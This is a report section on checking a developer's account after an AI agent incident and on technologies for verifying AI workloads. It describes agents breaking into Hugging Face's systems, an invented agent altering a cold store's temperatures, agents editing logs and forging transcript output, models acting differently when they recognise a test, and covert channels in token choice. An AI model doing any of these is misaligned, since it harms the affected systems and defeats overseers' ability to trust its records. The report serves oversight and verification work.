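| Records were incomplete and open to tampering | Nearly 10 per cent of activity on the board is missing from the transcripts, and subtle forgeries may remain | Timed logs stored where agents cannot reach them |
| OpenAI could redact anything not already public | Readers cannot see most of the reasoning METR collected or how OpenAI trained the model | Narrow categories for redaction, agreed before the incident |

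## Checking the developer's account and the repair

After an incident, a developer usually claims that its records are complete, that it knows what happened, that nothing similar happened elsewhere and that the repair works. Each claim needs a different test. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood Research could check some of the records and part of the account of what happened, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover similar incidents or the planned repair.

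Several examples below use Larkfield, the invented developer whose agent logged into a real cold store run by Winterbrook and raised the temperature of two vaccine rooms.

### Are the records complete?

A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a file. Hashes can protect a whole log if they form a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, each hash is found by adding the entry's number to the previous hash, multiplying the sum by 7 and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed number, here 100.

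| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens 12 files | (100 + 12) × 7 = 784 | 784 |
| 2. Agent sends 340 records to an outside server | (784 + 340) × 7 = 7,868 | 868 |
| 3. Agent deletes 5 files | (868 + 5) × 7 = 6,111 | 111 |

Suppose someone later changes 340 to 34. The second hash should now be 726 and the third 117, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find that the log doesn't match its hashes from entry 2 onwards. Deleting entry 2 would change the last hash to 523. A real hash function such as SHA-256 covers every character of an entry and produces a 64-character hash. Finding a different entry with the same hash is easy with the toy function, but SHA-256 was designed to make it impractical.

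However, a forger who can write to the whole log can change the entry and recalculate every hash after it, producing a consistent chain of 784, 726, 117. To make such changes detectable, the developer can send the newest hash to an outsider, such as the response team, once a minute. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents. But if the team holds 111 and the developer later produces a log ending in 117, the team knows that somebody has changed the log. The forger can then change only the last minute's entries without being detected.

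The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot write to it. METR found that some agents had edited activity logs inside the compartments where they were running. This did not affect the transcripts, which came from a different source. A log server should accept new entries, refuse changes to old ones and use different logins from the test machines. It should also have separate administrators, because an agent that gains administrator control of a group of machines can alter anything stored on them.

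A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. In one transcript that METR examined, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. The transcript instead showed "SPOOFTEST", with no pause, because a hidden process had run something else. Hashing that transcript would prove only that it hadn't been changed since it was hashed. Some activity was also lost before anyone could protect it, because resetting an agent's compartment erased the most recent part of its transcript.

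Responders check transcripts against network records and the victim's logs. Network records show when a machine connected to an address and how much data it sent, but encryption usually hides the content. If Larkfield's transcript shows an agent fetching a small web page but the gateway recorded 900 megabytes going out, the transcript is missing something. The victim's logs can show which account the agent used and what it changed.

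Investigators should compare the transcripts and Winterbrook's logs in both directions. Looking up each login from the logs in the transcripts can reveal missing transcripts. Looking up each action from the transcripts in the logs can reveal gaps in the logs, or actions that the agent only pretended to take. Investigators also have to check how far apart the two companies' clocks are, or they may mistake one event for two.

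Investigators can check a random sample instead of matching every action. METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the action that had written each one. Suppose Winterbrook's server recorded 5,000 actions, and investigators find 92 out of a random 100 in Larkfield's transcripts. The transcripts then probably cover between 85 and 96 per cent of the 5,000. The eight missing actions are worth examining, because if they all came from the same night, that would suggest a lost or deleted file.

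### Is this what happened?

An account is easier to test once investigators have broken it into statements that a record or an experiment could contradict. Larkfield's might look like this:

| Larkfield's statement | Where to check it | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Only two copies of the agent entered Winterbrook's system | Winterbrook's login records and the cloud company's network records | A login from a machine that was running a third copy |
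| They changed only the temperature | The copy of Winterbrook's server, compared with its last backup | A new account or an altered program |
| Nobody told them to do it | The saved instructions and every page and message the agents read | A hidden instruction on one of those pages |
| They were trying to save electricity | Repeated runs in which electricity is free | The agents still raise the temperature |
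| Staff learned of it when the technician rang | The alarm system's records of who opened which alert | An alert that someone opened and closed a week earlier |

The statement about motive needs to be tested by experiment because an agent's written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. If the agents still warm the rooms when electricity costs nothing, Larkfield has misunderstood them, and a repair based on that misunderstanding will probably fail.

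Details that two organisations recorded separately are especially good evidence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives an example. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. This combination was almost certainly not a coincidence, though a shared IP address alone might have been.

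Agreement between OpenAI's report and METR's is weaker evidence, because the two may share a source where they agree. OpenAI used some of METR's findings, and METR worked from OpenAI's data. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

### Did anything similar happen elsewhere?

A developer with millions of transcripts can't read them all, so a claim that nothing similar happened is mostly about records nobody has read. A random sample can test it. If a fraction *f* of the records is bad, a record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* random records are all clean is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one bad record is:

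**1 − (1 − *f*)^*k***

If 1 per cent of records are bad and investigators read 300, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad record, because the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

If they find no bad records, they can use the same formula to work out how common they might still be. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *f* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *f*)^*k* equal to 0.05 gives an *f* of about 3/*k*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean records the bound is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent.

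| Share of records that are bad | Random records needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time at 8 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 40 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 400 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,000 hours |

Reading transcripts at random is therefore a good way to detect common misbehaviour, but it will probably miss rare incidents. Suppose that Anthropic's 20 visa applications had come from 20 separate runs among a million. Reading 300 random transcripts would have given investigators a 0.6 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they had first narrowed the search to 5,000 runs that visited government websites, and all 20 were among them, reading 300 of those at random would have given them a 70 per cent chance.

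Investigators therefore need to search the runs with software and check a random sample of those it doesn't flag. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and said hindsight had made its searches better at finding this kind of behaviour. Such a search may still miss an agent that breaks a different rule in a different way.

The calculation depends on several assumptions that investigators can easily get wrong.

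**Investigators need a random sample of transcripts.** OpenAI found the first 285 or so transcripts it gave METR by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address. That was a reasonable way to study the attack, but METR could not tell from those transcripts how often agents misbehaved elsewhere. A developer could also hand over 300 transcripts from a week when little went wrong. To prevent this, it should first give the investigators a numbered list of every run, which they can check against the cloud company's bills. They should draw random numbers only after receiving the list, so that the developer cannot remove awkward runs once it knows which ones they will read.

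When agents work together, investigators may learn little more from 300 transcripts of three groups of 100 agents than from three independent transcripts. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader worried that coordination between agents might not be visible in any single transcript. Investigators should therefore sample whole groups and read their messages side by side.

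**Reviewers miss some bad records.** If a fraction *f* of records are bad and a reviewer notices a fraction *s* of the bad ones she reads, her chance of finding at least one in *k* records falls to 1 − (1 − *sf*)^*k*, and the upper bound on *f* after a clean sample rises to 3/(*sk*). When 1 per cent of records are bad, a reviewer who notices half of them has a 78 per cent chance of finding one in 300 records, and her upper bound after a clean sample is 2 per cent. She would have to read about 600 records to do as well as a reviewer who misses nothing. Planting known bad transcripts gives an estimate of *s*, but the estimate may be too high. METR's automated search for falsified commands missed a case involving the agent that had set up the message board.

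**A falsified transcript can look clean.** If agents have successfully hidden the misconduct in every bad transcript, *s* is zero and reading more transcripts won't help. Agents willing to break rules may also be more willing to alter evidence, so forgeries are likely to be concentrated among the bad transcripts. Investigators should compare at least part of the sample with network records before calling those transcripts clean. Otherwise their upper bound covers only misconduct that is visible in the transcripts.

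### Does the repair work?

The first step is to reproduce the fault. Suppose Larkfield runs the original agent 200 times in an isolated copy of the test, and it breaks the rules in 12 runs (6 per cent). Larkfield then applies the repair and gets 200 clean runs. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of that result would be less than one in 200,000. But if the original agent broke the rules in only one run in 200, an unrepaired agent would still pass all 200 about 37 per cent of the time. A developer that never measured the original rate can't tell how strongly 200 clean runs suggest that the repair worked.

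It should also test each part of the repair separately. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks involved, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is a large improvement for ChatGPT's users, but it does not show that the model itself has changed, and an internal agent running without that software would not benefit. Confirming a reduction of that size also takes many runs. If the original rate were 10 per cent, showing that it had dropped below 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 runs without a failure.

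OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer on some of the runs from the incident and reported that it would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions. To judge that repair, an outsider would need to know what share of the dangerous actions it flagged, how early it flagged them, and how often it flags harmless ones. An alert that arrives after the agent has taken a password is much less useful than one that stops the agent from taking it. Someone also has to act on the alert, and OpenAI's staff did not act on one they received in June.

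Next, the developer needs to test the repaired model on new tasks, because a model can learn to leave cold stores alone and still interfere with a hospital's heating. Outsiders should write these tasks, keep them secret from the engineers making the repair, and vary the website, the tools and the incentive to break a rule. Some tasks should be impossible, since such tasks helped to cause the Hugging Face attack. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before a developer relies on them, but using AI systems only where an agent that exceeded its task could not harm critical systems.

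#### When the model knows it is a test

All these results can be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a repaired agent still breaks the rules in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured failure rate will be 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true one. There is a 22 per cent chance that 300 test runs will show no failures, in which case the developer would report an upper bound of 1 per cent.

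An agent can also look more reckless than it is if it mistakes a real website for a practice copy, as the agent in the visa case may have done, although that mistake is itself dangerous.

Investigators can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real tasks, with names and files intact, up to the moment before the agent went wrong. They can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent that makes no such remark may still have noticed the test. Someone with access to the model's activations can look for internal signs of recognition. A developer should avoid training the model on the cases it will use to check the repair, because the model may learn to recognise those cases instead of learning to behave well. Behaviour under real conditions remains the best evidence, so the checks have to continue after the restart.

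#### Restarting

Before restarting anything, the developer should confirm that the old version is off. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down another saved version that was receiving little traffic. An outsider could look for versions still running by comparing the developer's list with cloud bills and the machines' power use.

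OpenAI then restarted in stages. It reviewed each piece of work individually before letting it resume, and some had to move to more secure environments first. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) quotes the company as keeping its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones helped to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding." This was a cautious approach, but "more evidence" is not a number. A developer under pressure to release a model may decide that it has enough evidence when the schedule requires it. It should write down the conditions before seeing the results. Larkfield's might be:

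| Stage | What runs | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | The repaired agent on fresh cases, with no route to the outside | 600 runs without a repeat, which puts the upper bound at 0.5% |
| Limited | A few machines behind a monitored gateway | Two weeks without a repeat, and staff stop a planted rogue agent within 15 minutes |
| Normal | All approved tests | Further checks after 30 days and six months |

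If the incident recurs, the agent should go back into isolation. If the developer then changes the repair, the count of clean runs has to restart from zero, because the earlier runs tested the previous version.

The later checks matter because a repair can stop working even if nobody changes it. OpenAI's report notes that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a security gap, and recommends having AI agents attack the defences continuously. Larkfield should also repeat its tests whenever it updates the model, gives the agent a new tool or changes the network.

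### Who should do the checking

A developer can run most of these tests itself, but the tests are supposed to check the developer's own account. Governments have begun to decide who else might run them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider each organization's expertise, its conflicts of interest and whether it depends on the company it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

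Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing audits needed for compliance with state law. CalMatters summarises a June version that also prohibited auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and let the state investigate violations. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

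The White House has a faster but looser arrangement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its AI accord in September. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

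The European Union appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel in June, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Under the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

| | California's verifiers | The accord's auditors | The EU's scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
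| Who pays | The company, at market rates that cannot depend on the result | The company that hires them | Public authorities |
| Who selects them | The state designates them, then the company chooses one | The company | The European Commission |
| Powers | None to demand evidence, and no company has to hire one | Whatever the contract grants | Alerts to the AI Office, and access to models when the Commission appoints members as evaluators |
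| Independence | No control by the company or operational dependence on it | Depends on the contract | The AI Act requires independence from AI providers |
| When available | After the state sets criteria, due by 2028 | From 31 December 2026, if the companies keep their promise | Now |

California's rule on payment addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, a bonus for a favourable report, but does less about repeat business. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years risks losing $8 million in future fees if it writes a harsh report after the first year, even though its fee for that report doesn't depend on the findings. An unpaid evaluator can face the same pressure if it wants access again, as METR's worry about future invitations showed.

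Having the whole industry pay helps only if the industry does not also control the work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, paid for by the leading developers, that would test models companies volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects that this would put the measurement "inside the institutions being measured". Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants the centre to publish its tests. He compares this with cryptography, where public scrutiny has made standards more trustworthy. The comparison only partly works, because a developer can train a model on a published test, whereas a cipher does not behave differently when someone examines it. The centre could publish its methods and old test cases while keeping the current ones secret.

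Public money can bring political pressure instead, a concern PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports about the same centre. The EU's panel is better protected from companies than California's verifiers, but it still relies on the Commission to use its powers. The panel's sixty experts also have other jobs, so they cannot supervise hundreds of test runs every time a developer repairs a model.

After a serious incident, the outside response team should choose the checker and pay it from the common fund that all developers pay into. The access agreement can include a right to evidence, which SB 813 lacks. Once California has designated its verifiers, the team could choose one of them. The checker should not have helped to design the repair. Its report should name the exact version of the model it tested, because a favourable result for one version proves little about the next.

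## How verification technologies work

After a checker approves a version of a model, someone has to confirm that the developer is running only that version. An outsider could inspect all the developer's machines, but this would expose model weights, customers' conversations and unreleased research, which few developers would allow. Several technologies let an outsider test one narrow claim while seeing little else.

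AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do two main kinds of work. Training changes a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers.

| Technology | Claim it can test | What the checker has to trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This machine started this software | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the machine | On sale, with known weaknesses |
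| Recomputation | This model did the logged work | The machine that repeats the work | Research systems that a cooperative company could adopt |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This model produced this reply | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | Prototype |
| Network tap | Everything leaving the data centre came from declared work | That there is no other way out | Design only |
| Power sensor | These chips are not training a model | The sensor and the recordings it compares against | Tests on single chips, and simulations of data centres |
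| Location check | This chip is within a certain distance | That the chip's secret key has not left it | Optional software |
| Agent identifier | This operator's agent sent this request | The operator's signing system | In use for some public agents |

Engineers are working on most of these at once. On 17 May 2026, two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, hosted a workshop called AViD alongside a major computer security conference. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how third parties could produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Most of the test results below came out after the workshop.

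### Attestation and confidential computing

Suppose Larkfield promises to run only its repaired agent. A machine that supports attestation contains a private key tied to the manufacturer. When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a hash of the software it is loading. The checker sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the hash. The random number stops Larkfield from replaying an old signature. The checker then confirms that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the hash matches the approved software.

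Confidential computing also encrypts the machine's memory while it is in use, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose attestation covers the software packages, the commands that start them and the storage attached to them. The program that runs the model starts only after another program has checked that the GPU is in its secure mode and has a valid attestation of its own. Users never check the GPU themselves, so they depend on the attested service to check it properly.

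An attestation identifies the model only if the hash covers the weights as well as the software. It also covers only the machines that the verifier checks, so Larkfield could attest 60 machines honestly and run the old agent on a 61st.

Physical access is a more basic weakness. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post from August 2026, notes that attestation is available now but Nvidia's protection for its H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements. This matters less when a developer rents machines from a cloud company, because the developer's staff can't easily open them, but a government that owns the building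 can.

### Recomputing samples of logged work

A checker can also establish which model did some work by rerunning a small part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the provider divide training or inference into blocks and record a hash of the model's state at each boundary. The checker then picks a block, loads its starting state into a secure machine, reruns the calculation and compares the result with the recorded end state. Checking a block requires only the states at its boundaries, so many machines can check different blocks at once.

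*IMMACULATE* (2026) audits inference at random. The provider first publishes a hash of its model. An auditor then sends queries that look like any other customer's and identifies itself only after the answers arrive, when it is too late for the provider to switch to the proper model. The provider must keep about a kilobyte of data per token, which is affordable even for a large incident. If the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation averaged two million tokens each, the extra data would fill 2.6 terabytes and cost about $52 a month to store at 2 cents a gigabyte. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses compact fingerprints of a model's activations to detect changes to the model.

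Rerunning a model doesn't always give exactly the same numbers, because chips round off intermediate results and may add them in a different order. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, which an operator can exploit to cheat. For example, where two words are almost equally likely, the operator could choose between them to spell out a secret message. Software that produces identical results every time would remove the need to tolerate differences. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software with its V4 model in April 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

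Recomputation would help a response team confirm that a particular model wrote the reasoning in a transcript. It would have helped less with the false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts, where the recorded command was not the one that ran. Rerunning the model can confirm that it wrote a command, but not what the machine did with it. Recomputation also can't reveal work that nobody logged.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

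A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that a model with secret weights produced a certain reply to a certain prompt. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that binds the provider to specific weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof for the reply. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, and producing a valid proof with a different model should be practically impossible.

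The obstacle has been the amount of extra computation required. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) estimated in February that the best such methods were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released a prototype called FlashProve, which reduced the overhead to about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load they tested. The remaining figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. One H100 can process about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights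 takes 39 minutes, but the provider needs to do it only once for about 16 million requests.

If proving that a reply came from the advertised model takes 72 times as much computation as generating it, a provider that serves its customers with 1,000 GPUs would need another 72,000 to prove every reply. Proving one reply in a thousand would take only 72 more. The customer has to choose which reply to test after receiving it, because otherwise the provider could use the advertised model only when it expected a test.

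Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A proof shows that the committed model produced a reply, but not that the model is safe or that the provider's other machines are idle. Researchers have also found that a "hollow" model can pass some of these proofs with little computation, which is a problem if an inspector treats the proof as evidence of how much computing took place.

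FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. But they don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe exactly the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

### Network taps

A data centre's secret work is of limited use to its owner if the results can't leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to control that exit:

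1. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet where the operator could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no signal.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same output.

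Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, give each side a copy of the signal. The operator can therefore check that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can check that the operator hasn't altered them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

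An operator could still hide information in a model's choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry about 0.1 bits per token even if the inspector reran the work. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. Without reruns, a token could carry about 17 bits, and the same theft would take about 20 minutes. Both estimates assume that the operator controls every word the data centre sends out. Faking hardware failures would carry only about a thousand bits a day.

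The design also assumes that guards and inspections have closed every other route, such as a hidden radio. It stops results from leaving the data centre but doesn't stop the work itself, and an agent doing forbidden research there might need to send out only a short answer. Nobody has built the full device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

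### Power and other analogue sensors

Chips report their power use and temperature, but the operator's software reads those reports and could forge them. An inspector can avoid this problem by clamping a sensor around a power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put such a sensor on the supply to a single Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training was especially recognisable because the chip's power use dipped briefly when it updated the model's weights.

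They then tried four ways to disguise training as inference, and tested each with a detector trained on the other three. Three of the disguises were caught at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth, which mixes small updates to a few added weights with long stretches of ordinary inference, was caught in only 48 to 88 per cent of recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

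*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what idle time and permitted inference look like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that false alarm rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Large training runs use thousands of chips together, so an inspector could ignore isolated alarms and respond when many chips raise one at once. But nobody has shown how well that works in a real data centre. The method also depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal and never raise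 an alarm. Inspectors should therefore control the machine during the recording.

A single meter for a whole building would be easier to install than one for each chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from two power readings a second, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of eight disguises evaded the detector: varying the amount of work in each step hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise also required 93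 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. However, the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger the detector.

Power meters are much worse at measuring how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved and on settings the operator controls. Suppose a data centre declares work that takes up half its capacity, and an honest operation might use anywhere from 6 to 10 units of energy. The inspector has to accept any total up to 10 units per declared operation. If the operator does the declared work at 6 units each, that leaves 4 units per operation for secret operations, which use 5 each. It can then hide four secret operations for every five declared ones, taking up 40 per cent of the data centre's capacity.

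In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out the general formula and measured the ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They also devised a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. When the inspector could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent in the most restricted case. Power sensors therefore detect training well, but counting operations also requires recomputation.

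### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A station sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the station times the reply. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is within:

**300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km**

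Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which gives a distance of about 1,000 km. The checker should use this figure only if it knows the route, because radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at almost the full speed of light.

Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. If the chip is 200 km away by fibre, the signal needs 2 milliseconds for the round trip. A busy router or the signing might add another 8 milliseconds. The 10-millisecond total would still correctly place the chip within 1,000 km, but not very precisely. A fast answer therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it has moved.

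A relay doesn't get around this limit. Suppose a smuggler has taken a chip to Shanghai and left a server next to the station in Singapore to forward the questions. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, so a round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 38 through fibre. The relay can save time only by signing the answer itself, which requires the chip's private key. An attack that extracts keys would defeat the location check too. The random number also has to be unpredictable, or the smuggler could send the answer before the question arrived.

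If the chip answers the Singapore station within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China, but it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Stations in other cities can narrow the area, since the chip has to be in range of all of them. In 2025 Nvidia built optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays like these. Even an exact location wouldn't show what the chip is doing or who is using it over the internet.

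### Identifiers that trace an agent to its operator

An identifier could have connected the false Philadelphia tip with Anthropic as soon as the police received it. An agent's operator registers a public key under its name. A gateway then signs every request the operator's agents send and adds a run number. A website can check the signature against the registered key and store the signature. If something goes wrong, the website's owner gives the run number to the operator, which can find the right transcript in minutes. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025.

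The agent must not have access to the signing program, because it could then remove its signature or steal the key. A sandbox, which limits the programs and connections an agent can use, could prevent this access. *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* (Daws, 2026) describes a platform built around sandboxes and hardware monitoring.

Identifiers work best for agents that make mistakes while using permitted connections, as in the Philadelphia and visa cases. They would do less for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because agents that find an unintended route to the internet also bypass the gateway that signs their requests. People running open-weight models can also leave the signature out. A website should therefore never assume that an unsigned request came from a person. If every signed request carried the same personal number, websites could track users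 across the internet, so the number should identify the run, and only the operator should be able to connect it to a customer.

### One incident or an agreement between rivals

In most incident investigations, the developer has already admitted that something happened. Its staff may hide embarrassing facts, but they are unlikely to open chips to extract cryptographic keys. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would have to assume that the other might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Inspectors would also have to show that no secret work was happening anywhere, which is much harder than explaining one event.

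| Tool | Incident at a cooperative company | Agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Shows which machines run the repaired version | Weak alone, since the owner can tamper with chips and one side may have to trust the other's chip makers |
| Recomputation | Checks that the model wrote the transcript | Checks declared work at a facility both sides accept |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Let customers confirm that they are getting the tested model | Show which model answered without revealing its weights |
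| Network taps | Show where the agent connected and how much it sent | Make it harder to send out the results of secret work |
| Power sensors | Help find forgotten copies that are still running | Detect undeclared training at known sites |
| Location checks | Little use | Show whether declared chips have moved |
| Agent identifiers | Lead from the victim's logs to the transcript | Help with accidents, but a state that wants to hide can leave them out |

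Recomputation and network taps are the most useful tools for both investigating incidents and verifying agreements. They also need similar preparation: complete logs, software that gives repeatable results, and a gateway for all traffic. A developer that installs these to investigate its own incidents will already have much of what inspectors would need. Attestation also serves both purposes, but rivals checking each other would need another tool to back it up. Location checks are mainly useful for agreements and export controls, and identifiers are mainly for incidents.

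### What rivals would have to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study for RAND, break the problem into parts that the following questions express:

- Did the declared work really happen as described?
- Did it comply with the agreement?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Are there undeclared chips?

Recomputation can answer the first. Answering the second requires someone to examine the training or test the model, preferably in a secure facility that doesn't reveal it to the other side. Network taps and power sensors help with the third.

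The fourth question is the hardest to answer with sensors, because inspectors can install sensors only at sites they know about. Baker and colleagues therefore combine three technical layers (security features in chips, network taps and analogue sensors) with three that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. One of their suggestions for undeclared chips is a licensing system that disables servers whose licences have lapsed.

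Using several layers of verification means a cheat has to defeat all of them. If each of three layers missed a violation 20 per cent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But failures are often related. A secret data centre has no taps, sensors or attestation, so more equipment at declared sites wouldn't help find it, though a report from a single engineer might.

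The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's July 2025 study, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues, proposed "digital perimeters" around groups of AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues, who developed their gateway from this and similar ideas, explain that such a perimeter commits the operator to a record of the traffic crossing it. The operator can keep the contents private but can't later substitute a different version. This suits rivals because each would refuse to let the other read its data but could agree to both holding the hashes.

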